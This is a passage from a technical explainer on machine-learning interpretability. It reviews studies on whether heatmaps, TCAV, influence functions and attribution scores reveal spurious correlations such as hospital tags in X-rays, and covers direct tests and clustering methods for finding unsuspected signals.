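So heatmaps worked for only one of the four bugs, and that bug covered a large, obvious part of the picture. For wrong labels, training-data attribution looked more promising. When the researchers ranked training images by each image's influence on its own loss, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled image. They tried this on only 50 examples and called for more tests.

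Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. Depending on the type of heatmap, the median rating was 3 or 4 for the normal model and 2 or 3 for the one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the second model highlighted unexpected areas, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers point out that people might rely more on heatmaps when they cannot recognise a wrong answer themselves.

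In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) studied mistakes more directly. They showed online workers an image that a classifier had got wrong, along with the correct label, and asked them to pick the classifier's answer from five options. Some workers also saw five heatmaps from three methods. In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without. The second experiment used the same 200 images in both conditions, with different workers in each. Accuracy was again lower with heatmaps, at 63% compared with 73% without.

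The harm depended on the type of mistake. These are the results of the second experiment:

| Probable cause of the mistake | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| The model looked at only part of the object | 57% | 52% |
| It chose another object in the picture | 74% | 71% |
| It confused two things that look alike | 66% | 84% |
| It relied on the background or setting | 41% | 59% |

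The small gains in the first two rows could be due to chance, but they make sense because a heatmap can show which object or part the model used, though not why two objects look alike. The four wrong options were chosen at random from 1,000 classes, so people could often guess the answer from its resemblance to the picture, and the heatmaps may have distracted them. We can't tell from the study how a trained engineer would do with a single map of the margin between two classes.

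Newer research supports the idea that a bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied a few of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then tried to predict its answers on new images. Uninformative explanations made them worse at this. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews other experiments in which incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, especially among non-experts. It also describes a study of several image tasks that found no clear link between the measured correctness of explanations and how well people could predict the model's answers. One possible reason is that people can often understand a picture without the explanation. The paper therefore recommends experiments that vary correctness by degrees, in tasks where people need the explanation.

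In both studies from 2020, people learned more from labels and predictions than from heatmaps. An engineer can therefore use an attribution to decide what to change in the input, then look at the new prediction. If the scores for the healthy knee are highest on the tag, she can remove the tag, run the classifier again and see whether it still predicts "arthritis".

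## How do you confirm a spurious correlation you already suspect?

The most direct way to confirm a suspected spurious correlation is to add the signal to inputs that lack it and count how often the prediction changes. If an engineer suspects that a knee classifier relies on hospital tags, she can paste a tag onto untagged X-rays and see how many the model now labels as arthritic. This test doesn't require attribution. Attribution methods can add detail, but in experiments with planted signals they have often missed a signal the model used or highlighted one it didn't use.

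### Add the signal and count the changes

Adebayo and colleagues, in the 2022 study that introduced the engineer and her hospital tag, call the result of this test the spurious score. For a signal that goes with class $j$, it is

$$P\big(\text{prediction with the signal is } j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without it is not } j\big)$$

Suppose the engineer has 500 untagged X-rays and the model labels 100 of them as arthritic. She pastes a tag onto the other 400, and the model now labels 360 of those as arthritic. The spurious score is 360/400, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as reliant on a signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class. These cut-offs separate the models into two clearly different groups, which suits an experiment, but in practice a score of 0.4 would also indicate a serious fault.

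The score counts only changed predictions, so it can miss a weaker effect. In the previous section's example, the tag adds 5 to the margin of arthritis over healthy. If the model favours "healthy" by 6 before the engineer adds the tag, it still favours "healthy" by 1 with the tag, and the test records no change. The average change in the margin is therefore worth recording too.

The pasted tag should look like the real ones. The engineer should also paste in a plain patch of the same size to check whether any unfamiliar object changes the prediction. She can run the test in reverse by removing tags from images that have them, but she then has to choose what to put in their place.

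*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) also suggests comparing images with and without a known artifact. The test is harder when the signal is difficult to change by itself. Image-editing software can add a tag or blur a background, but a different make of scanner might alter the noise, contrast and sharpness of the whole image in ways that are hard to imitate.

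### How well do saliency maps show a known signal?

Adebayo and colleagues trained models on three tasks: estimating a child's bone-age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then used the spurious score to identify which models actually relied on the signal.

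They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. They compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal, using a standard measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the tag on bone-age images:

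| Method | Reliant model's map and the ideal map | Normal model's map and the ideal map | The two models' maps of untagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

When the model relied on the tag, all four methods showed it fairly well, with similarities to the ideal map of 0.65 to 0.81. But maps from normal models, which largely ignored the tag, also had similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. On dog photographs, plain gradients gave a higher similarity for normal models (0.76) than for models that relied on the tag (0.71). A map that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. One possible reason is that tags have sharp edges, which some methods highlight whatever the model has learned. Areas that are blank in both maps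 also count towards the similarity, which may have raised all the numbers.

The ideal map may also be wrong. A high spurious score shows that the tag is enough to change most predictions, but the model may still use the bones to some extent. A map that attributes some importance to the bones could therefore be accurate and still score lower because it doesn't match the ideal.

The methods did much worse on the blurred background. Across the three tasks, the similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35. But another table in the paper's appendix appears to report the same comparison for bone-age images, with similarities of 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper does not explain the difference. A weak result for blur would make sense, because a heatmap can highlight the background but cannot show that its sharpness matters.

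To check a visible signal, Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining images that contain it and attributing the score of the class associated with it. For the knee classifier, that means using tagged X-rays and attributing the arthritis score or, better, the arthritis score minus the healthy score. Normal models' maps can highlight the tag too, so it also helps to compare the map with one from a model known not to use the tag.

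### Do maps of clean images look normal?

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether an engineer could detect the problem from the maps if she did not suspect the tag and looked only at untagged images. They compared maps of these images from models that relied on the tag with maps from normal models, since she would have no warning if the two looked similar. They concluded that the methods do not reveal a spurious signal the engineer does not already suspect.

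The results for the tag support this conclusion less clearly than the paper suggests. Even on images with no tag, three of the four methods gave different maps for reliant and normal models, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 across all three tasks, which is weak by the paper's scale. Only Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps, at 0.64 to 0.75.

Still, the difference would probably not have helped the engineer much, because she has one model and usually no normal version to compare it with. Even with both, she would see that the maps differ but not that a hospital tag is the reason. Two normal models trained from different random weights might also produce rather different maps, and the paper gives no number for that comparison.

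### Concepts and training examples

The same study tested TCAV, which measures how a class score responds to a named concept. For the bone-age models, the concepts included the planted signals and six regions of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist. When the researchers tested a planted signal by name, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

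Testing only the medical concepts showed no statistically significant difference between reliant and normal models. This is limited evidence, because a test with so few concepts could easily miss a real difference. But the result fits how TCAV works, since each score concerns only the concept the engineer chose.

The researchers also used influence functions to rank training images by their effect on the loss for a test image. To save computation, they applied the functions to a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network. When the test image contained the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the model relied on the signal than if it didn't. This was true of all three signals, including the blur.

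But a common way to judge such a ranking, counting how many of the top training images share the test image's class, was misleading. A higher count is supposed to mean a better ranking, yet the count rose for models that relied on the spurious signal, probably because all the training images with the signal belonged to one class. So an engineer should look at the top-ranked images themselves, starting from a test image that contains the suspected signal.

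### Can people use these explanations to reject a bad model?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 51 were researchers or practitioners in the field. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Adebayo and colleagues told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

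| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Reliant model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who knew what to look for, only those with TCAV scores rejected the model that relied on the spurious signal, with a median of 2. No group clearly rejected it without knowing what to look for. TCAV had a practical advantage here because its results are labeled with the signal's name, whereas people have to interpret a heatmap themselves.

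Some of the other explanations helped. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the reliant model a median rating one point lower than the normal model's. But the reliant model's median was still 3, a neutral rating that would probably not stop anyone from deploying it. Warning the people who saw SmoothGrad maps did not change either model's median.

Medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure, and many of the participants had little experience with machine learning. Participants also couldn't add the signal to an image and watch the prediction change, which would have been the most useful comparison for an engineer who already suspects a spurious correlation.

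### Training a model that has to use the signal

Planting a signal does not guarantee that a model will use it, because the original features may predict the label just as well. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in the 2020 debugging tests that put birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. A model trained on those images was accurate when given only the background or only the animal, so a correct attribution map would not have to highlight the background alone.

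Their solution is to make the original features less informative:

1. Take images of two similar bird species and keep each label with probability $r$, otherwise swapping it.
2. Add an artifact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is "positive".
3. Train a model on the result. Without using the artifact, its expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of $r$ and $1 - r$.

With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random and only the artifact predicts them, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the artifact for almost all its correct answers.

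Zhou and colleagues trained 100 such models with five kinds of artifact: watermarks, blur, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Seventy percent of the models reached over 95% accuracy on test images. For each model, the researchers measured what share of the attribution fell in the part of the image that the artifact could affect. This share should be close to 100%, but no attribution method achieved that consistently. SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values, did best, averaging 69% when the artifact covered 40% of the image. A map that spread its scores evenly would get 40%.

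The methods often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A model can learn to answer "positive" when it finds a watermark and "negative" otherwise, so the missing watermark explains the negative answer. Methods that cover parts of the image can hide a watermark but cannot easily add one. An engineer who looks only at negative predictions could therefore miss the fault.

Zhou and colleagues also varied $r$, so that the birds' own features became partly useful again. Shapley values of accuracy give a benchmark for how much credit the artifact should then get. If $r = 0.8$ and the model is always right, its accuracy is 50% with no information, at most 80% with only the original features, and 100% with the artifact. At the 80% limit, the artifact's Shapley value is

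$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.8)\big] = 0.35$$

and the original features get $\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.8 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.15$. So the artifact should receive at least 70% of the total credit. SHAP's attributions for the watermark fell as $r$ rose, as one would expect, but most other combinations of method and artifact showed no such pattern. This comparison is less strict than the one with random labels, because most of the maps explain a class score and not accuracy.

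The paper recommends a "dry run" before applying an attribution method to the real model. The engineer trains a similar model that has to use a known signal, then checks that the method highlights that signal. This takes much more work than pasting a tag onto a few hundred images, but it shows whether the method can detect that kind of signal. The dry run should include faint signals as well as obvious ones. When the researchers made watermarks less visible, SHAP assigned them less importance, although the models still relied on them.

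### Planted words in text

Attribution can work much better on text, but only with the right settings. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted special words in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest case, one word determined the label. In the others, a word determined the label only if another special word was also present, or the order of two words determined it.

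The researchers confirmed that the models had learned these rules. Models trained with the planted words were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts in which the rule determined the label. Models trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label.

They then measured precision, the share of top-ranked words that had been planted. If the rule involved two words, they looked at the top two. The table shows the lowest and highest precision across three datasets and three rules for two models, BERT and an LSTM. BERT is a transformer language model, and an LSTM is an older type of network that processes words in sequence.

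| Score for each word | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Average of the gradient's entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline for BERT | 0.47–0.99 | not applicable |
| LIME with 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the word's gradient is also a list, and you have to turn it into a single score. If the entries are 3 and −3, their average is 0 but the gradient's length is about 4.2. Averaging lets large effects cancel, which would explain why it did so badly.

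Choosing the logit or the probability mattered only for integrated gradients. The earlier formulas predict this, because the logit in this study is the log-odds. For BERT with a baseline of mask tokens, switching from the logit to the probability lowered precision in all nine tests, in one case from 0.69 to 0.28.

Testing with too simple a shortcut could also be misleading. For the LSTM, gradient × input found the single planted word every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 for one of the two-word rules. A dry run should therefore use a shortcut about as complicated as the one the engineer suspects. These results come from one training run per model. The planted words were also new to the vocabulary, so a shortcut made of ordinary words might be harder to find.

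Attention weights did worse in a similar test. These weights control how much a network draws on each word, and people often treat them as measures of importance. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

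### Two models can have the same score and behave differently

These failures might suggest that engineers just need a better method or better settings. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods has a more basic limit. The theorems cover any method with two properties:

- **Completeness** is the sum rule, with the average baseline output as the starting point.
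- **Linearity** means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and the usual form of Shapley values have both properties. Together, the properties determine the score of any feature that makes a separate contribution to the output. If a tag with brightness $t$ contributes $g(t)$, its score is

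$$\phi = g(t) - \mathbb{E}\big[g(T)\big]$$

where $T$ is its brightness in the baseline. The score depends on $g$ at the actual brightness and at the baseline, and on nothing in between. The table shows four possible functions, with an actual brightness of 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Contribution of the tag, $g(t)$ | Score | Effect of dimming the tag to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1 | falls by 0.1 |
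| $2t$ up to $t = 0.5$, then constant at 1 | 1 | no change |
| $4t$ up to $t = 0.5$, then $3 - 2t$ | 1 | rises by 0.2 |
| $\lvert 2t - 1\rvert$ | 0 | falls by 0.2 |

Three of the functions give the same score, but dimming the tag lowers the output for one, raises it for another and has no effect on the third. The fourth gives a score of zero, although its output clearly responds to the tag.

The general proof uses the same idea. The model can behave in any way within some range of the actual input, and outside that range its function continues as a straight line. Changing the slope of this line changes the average baseline output without affecting the model's behaviour near the input, so for any chosen score, some slope gives exactly that score. Any score is therefore compatible with any behaviour near the input.

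Now suppose that an engineer uses the scores to decide whether a model responds to changes in the tag. Her rule has a sensitivity (how reliably it detects models that respond) and a specificity (how reliably it clears models that do not). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over all the possible models,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule based only on these scores can guarantee better results than guessing. A high score does not prove that the model would respond if the tag changed, nor does a score of zero prove that it wouldn't.

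### When does the theorem apply?

The theorem applies only if the model class is flexible enough to include the constructed functions, as most neural networks are. It doesn't apply if the engineer knows the model is linear, for example. The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes she is asking about.

The second condition matters for the hospital tag. Suppose she wants to know the effect of removing the tag completely, and her baseline is the same X-ray without it. The two images differ only in the tag, so with integrated gradients or baseline Shapley values, the scores of the tag's pixels add up to the exact effect of removing it. The theorem does not rule this out, but she could get the same number by running the model on both images and subtracting, which is the direct test.

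A worst-case theorem also doesn't show how well the methods work on ordinary trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the scores could identify the features the output was most sensitive to. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the models may have been simpler, but no method did well on images.

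The image result is weaker evidence about hospital tags than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel. Changing one pixel usually has almost no effect, but a tag covers hundreds of pixels. The result for gradients on tables is more useful. Gradients measure the response to very small changes, so they suit questions about such changes better than a score that also depends on a distant baseline.

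Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead. If the output cannot change too fast, a small number of random tests will probably detect any sizeable response. Let $L$ be the steepest possible slope, $\delta$ the range of changes and $\varepsilon$ the smallest response worth detecting. With $n$ tests of one feature, they prove a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

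with no false alarms. For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five tests give a sensitivity of 92%. The number grows very quickly when several features can change together, and for ten watermark pixels it is roughly 20,000. That is the cost of searching for any response to any combination of pixel values. An engineer who suspects a particular tag can test that tag alone, with one extra run per image.

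### Can different assumptions make the scores more useful?

One reply is that attributions become more informative if you know something else about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs. It proves that Shapley values are uninformative if a decision tree could have any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow enough. Gradients are likewise informative if the model's slope and curvature are known to be small enough. In the table above, an engineer who knew that the tag's contribution was a straight line could conclude from a score of 1 that dimming the tag would lower the output.

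These results are for tabular data, and the behaviour of large image classifiers is harder to bound in this way. Günther and colleagues also suggest that uninformative explanations may matter less in debugging than in legal or safety-critical uses. That seems right as long as the engineer treats a score as a suggestion and tests it.

Another reply is to give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness is too restrictive when combined with the rule that an unused feature must score zero. They show that, for smooth models, methods that satisfy both rules and a version of linearity give roughly the gradient times the difference between input and baseline. They keep only linearity and first assign scores to simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Adding up many of these functions approximates any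 continuous model, and adding up their scores gives the attribution.

With their simplest choice and two features between 0 and 1, the score of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy$$

which is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other one varies. This avoids the theorem's assumptions but not the underlying problem. If the output is one of the four functions in the table and ignores the second feature, the tag now scores 1 in every case. The unused feature also gets a score. For $f = t$ it is 1/2, which would be a false alarm for anyone looking for a spurious correlation.

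The framework allows many other scores, because a score can be any weighted sum of the model's outputs. Giving a weight of 1 to the tagged image, −1 to the same image without the tag, and 0 to everything else produces the same difference as the direct test. So the framework can give a useful answer, but only if the engineer decides which change to measure.

Even a correct test result applies only to the model the engineer tested. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when columns of a table are correlated, no ranking of their importance can always match the trained model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. If two columns are interchangeable, retraining with a different random seed reverses their order about half the time. Averaging the scores over many models makes the result stable but leaves the two columns tied. Likewise, if a hospital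 tag and a type of image border always appear together, one model may rely on the tag and the next on the border. The engineer should therefore repeat the direct test after retraining, and also test any other signal that tends to appear with the one she suspects.

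## How do you look for a spurious correlation nobody has suspected?

Reading explanations one at a time is a poor way to search for an unknown signal. A heatmap can highlight a hospital tag only if the X-ray has one. If 1% of the images have a tag, ten randomly chosen heatmaps have only about a 10% chance of including a tagged image. And a person who sees the tag highlighted once may not think it matters. In the user study from the previous section, none of the groups that didn't know what to look for clearly rejected the faulty model.

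It works better to collect explanations for many inputs, sort them into groups and have a person judge each group than to examine explanations one at a time. A hundred heatmaps that all highlight the same corner are much harder to dismiss than one. Any signal that looks suspicious can then be tested directly by adding it to clean inputs.

### Tables come with a list of candidates

The search is easiest in a table, because the columns are already a list of candidates. The hospital table from earlier had 2,185 columns, and a computer can score and shuffle each one. The engineer then has to decide which of the influential columns should not affect the prediction. She should consider even the columns that lower the held-out loss, since a spurious correlation often does.

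The list can miss a signal that depends on two columns together, and there are about 2.4 million pairs to check. It also misses signals that have no column, such as the public holidays in the office building.

Nobody can write such a list for images. A grid of 14 × 14 patches contains 11,025 rectangles, and each could show anything. Text is in between, because you can list every word but not every phrase, style or layout. For both images and text, the search has to produce the candidates as well as test them.

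### Clustering saliency maps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers of PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with labels such as "horse" and "car". One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier. They attributed each model's output for one class to the pixels of the image.

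Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output and passes credit back through the model one layer at a time. If neuron $j$ has credit $R_j$, and input $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to it, that input receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

For example, if a neuron has a credit of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

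For some horse pictures, the Fisher vector model's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues first found the tag by reading individual heatmaps. They then developed a clustering method, SpRAy, that could find such patterns with less reading:

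1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and use spectral clustering to group them.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and show those groups to a person.

The gap in step 4 indicates how many groups the heatmaps form. For example, suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. Spectral clustering uses these similarities to build a matrix called the graph Laplacian, whose eigenvalues here are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

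The method found four groups among the horse pictures. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other equestrian surroundings. In the remaining two, it relied on the source tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other.

A direct test confirmed that the model relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the model's confidence in "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". By contrast, removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's predictions for the horse pictures.

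The neural network had a different fault, which is better evidence for clustering because the researchers had missed it when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of each picture. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. SpRAy showed that the aeroplane heatmaps fell into distinct groups, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

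A person only has to check a few groups per class. But the method compares heatmaps position by position, which is probably why the same tag produced two groups. A tag that could appear anywhere might be scattered over many groups, and a very rare one might not form a group at all. Like other heatmap methods, it would also miss a spurious correlation with blur.

### Having people label internal features

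A network's internal features can bring together images in which the same thing appears in different places. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used the neurons in the last layer before the logits. At that point the logit of class $c$ is a simple sum,

$$z_c = \sum_j w_{cj}h_j + b_c$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{cj}$ is its weight for the class and $b_c$ is a constant. The neuron's share of the logit is therefore exactly $w_{cj}h_j$. The procedure is as follows:

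1. Take a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs, because its neurons tend to respond to things people can recognise.
2. For each class, average each neuron's share of the logit over the training images that the network assigns to that class. Keep the five neurons with the highest averages.
3. For each neuron, collect the five images that activate it most, heatmaps of where it responds, and altered copies that exaggerate whatever it responds to.
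4. Ask five crowd workers whether this is part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most choose either of the last two, count the feature as spurious for that class.
5. Add noise to the highlighted regions and measure how much accuracy falls in the model of interest.

The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

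The workers judged 160 of 1,160 features from 232 ImageNet classes to be spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features out of 5,000, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. Five workers judged each feature, so the labelling took about 25,000 judgements, far fewer than inspecting every image would take.

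Step 5 matters because the workers label what a feature shows, not how much a model relies on it. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 95.4% accurate on the class "drake". Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while adding noise to the bird lowered it by at most 4.6%. Singla and Feizi used noise instead of black patches to keep the content visible and reduce missingness bias.

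The test should use the engineer's own model, since the labelled features come from a different network. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues added noise separately to objects and backgrounds, and found that training ResNets to resist malicious changes to their inputs made them more sensitive to the background relative to the object. A search in such a network may therefore turn up background signals that matter less to an ordinary model.

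Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their approach may miss signals that a heatmap can't display, such as gender or race. Five neurons may also be too few, since more spurious features appeared at ranks four and five than at the higher ranks. Ranking neurons by how much they contribute to a margin, rather than to a single logit, would leave more of the five places for neurons that help the model choose between classes.

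### Signals that appear in only some of the images

Averaging over a class can hide a signal that appears in only some of its images. Suppose one neuron contributes 3 to the "hummingbird" logit in every picture, while another contributes 10 in the 15% of pictures with a bird feeder and 0 in the rest. Their averages are 3 and 1.5, so the feeder neuron ranks lower. Ranking by variance puts it first, because its contribution has a variance of 12.75 and the other's has 0.

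In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) use principal component analysis to find combinations of neurons whose contributions to a class's logit vary most among images of that class. The contributions of these components add up to the difference between an image's logit and the class average.

For each class, a person looked at ten components. Each component came with five training images and a picture generated from plain grey to activate it strongly. If the generated picture showed a hummingbird feeder and no bird, the feeder alone was probably enough to trigger the prediction. One researcher labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per class, and a second person checked the suspicious ones. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes, including the feeder, which Singla and Feizi's method had missed.

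To test the candidates, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million photographs for ones that contained the signal but not the object. They found feeders that four classifiers all labelled "hummingbird", graffiti labelled "freight car" and eucalyptus plants labelled "koala". Some pictures showed a bee on the feeder, and the models still predicted "hummingbird" although "bee" was one of the classes.

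Real photographs avoid the artefacts of pasting and masking. But the researchers kept only pictures that the models got wrong, so these examples prove that the mistake happens but don't show how often. The spurious score from the previous section gives a rate because it covers all the images tested.

### Measuring reliance on tokens outside the object

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, replace the human judgement of features with boxes that people have already drawn around the objects. The explained quantity is the probability of the correct class, and the units are the transformer's 196 tokens. The influence of token $k$ is the fall in probability when the token is left out:

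$$\Delta_k = p - p_{-k}$$

They then compare the tokens outside the box with those inside it, using either the largest influence or the average:

$$\text{maximum ratio} = \frac{\max_{\text{outside}}\Delta_k}{\max_{\text{inside}}\Delta_k}, \qquad \text{average ratio} = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{outside}}\,\Delta_k}{\text{mean}_{\text{inside}}\,\Delta_k}$$

A ratio above 1 means the surroundings matter more than the object. Suppose the object covers two tokens with influences of 0.10 and 0.02, and a watermark covers one token with an influence of 0.15. If the other tokens have no influence, the maximum ratio is 1.5 but the average ratio is only about 0.01, because the average spreads the watermark's influence over the 194 tokens outside the object.

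Kang and colleagues applied this to ImageNet, leaving out images in which the object filled nearly the whole image. Their three models had the same architecture but were trained differently. One learned from labels alone. The other two first learned without labels, one by DINO, in which one network learns from another, and the other by MAE, in which the network reconstructs missing parts of images. The table shows the average ratios for 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly and 12,458 that at least one got wrong.

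| Training | Maximum ratio, all correct | Maximum ratio, some wrong | Average ratio, all correct | Average ratio, some wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

DINO relied least on the surroundings, especially in images that all the models classified correctly. Kang and colleagues also conclude that models rely less on spurious signals in images they classify correctly. The maximum ratio supports this, but the average ratio suggests the opposite for two of the three models.

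Sorting images by the maximum ratio revealed several in which the models relied on a watermark. Among correctly classified images, the classes with the highest ratios were "space bar", "ping-pong ball" and "puck" for all three models. These objects are often small, which probably explains some of the high ratios. If a ball covers one token, the ratio compares a single influence with the largest of 195 others, so it would nearly always exceed 1 even if the influences were random. An engineer could check this by moving the box to random positions and recomputing the ratio.

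A high ratio can also come from a poorly drawn box or from sensible use of context. In one picture of a rapeseed field, for example, the box covered only a few plants. So someone still has to look at the images, as Kang and colleagues did for several hundred.

The method would miss a watermark printed over the object, because it counts everything inside the box as legitimate. It could also miss a large tag, because it removes only one token at a time. Kang and colleagues did not validate the ratios against known spurious signals, so it isn't clear how many of these signals the method finds.

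### Does the training method matter, or the data?

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, conclude that a model's reliance on spurious signals depends far more on its training data than on how it is trained, which seems to conflict with the DINO result. They used the 630 labelled features to sort the images in each class by how strongly the spurious signals appeared. For otters, pictures with a lot of water were at one end and pictures of otters on land at the other. They then measured the difference in accuracy between the two ends for 89 models, and found that mostly the same classes had large gaps across models.

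The two findings are compatible. If one model has gaps of 40, 20 and 10 points in three classes and another has gaps of 20, 10 and 5, their gaps are perfectly correlated, although the second model relies on the signals half as much. The data may determine which signals are available, while the training method affects how heavily a model uses them. This would also explain why the same three classes came first for all of Kang and colleagues' models. An engineer can take candidate signals from another model trained on the same data, but she has to measure how much her own model relies on them.

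The accuracy gap isn't a direct test, since otters on land may be harder to recognise for other reasons. In some classes the gap was negative, meaning the models did worse when the signal was present. This happened when the signal was more strongly linked to another class, and many of the images had wrong labels or contained several objects.

Wang and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for the search by keeping the features of an existing network and training only a new final layer. They tried this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs often used to study a known link between hair colour and gender. The features for "blond hair" and "brown hair" responded to faces, and the images at the top and bottom of the ranking differed in skin colour. As far as they knew, nobody had reported the link to skin colour before.

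### Starting from the errors

Another approach is to collect the examples with the highest loss and look for what they have in common. This explains the model's error in terms of groups of examples. Barlow, an early method that Singla and Feizi describe, selects the internal features most informative about whether the model is wrong. It then fits a decision tree that splits the images until some branches have a high concentration of errors, and a person inspects those branches.

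This approach can miss a spurious feature that the model relies on, which is why Singla and Feizi chose not to use errors. A held-out set might contain 500 arthritic knees, all with a hospital tag, and 500 healthy knees without one. If the model gets 5% of each group wrong, the tag carries no information about the errors, and the method will not select it, however much the model relies on it.

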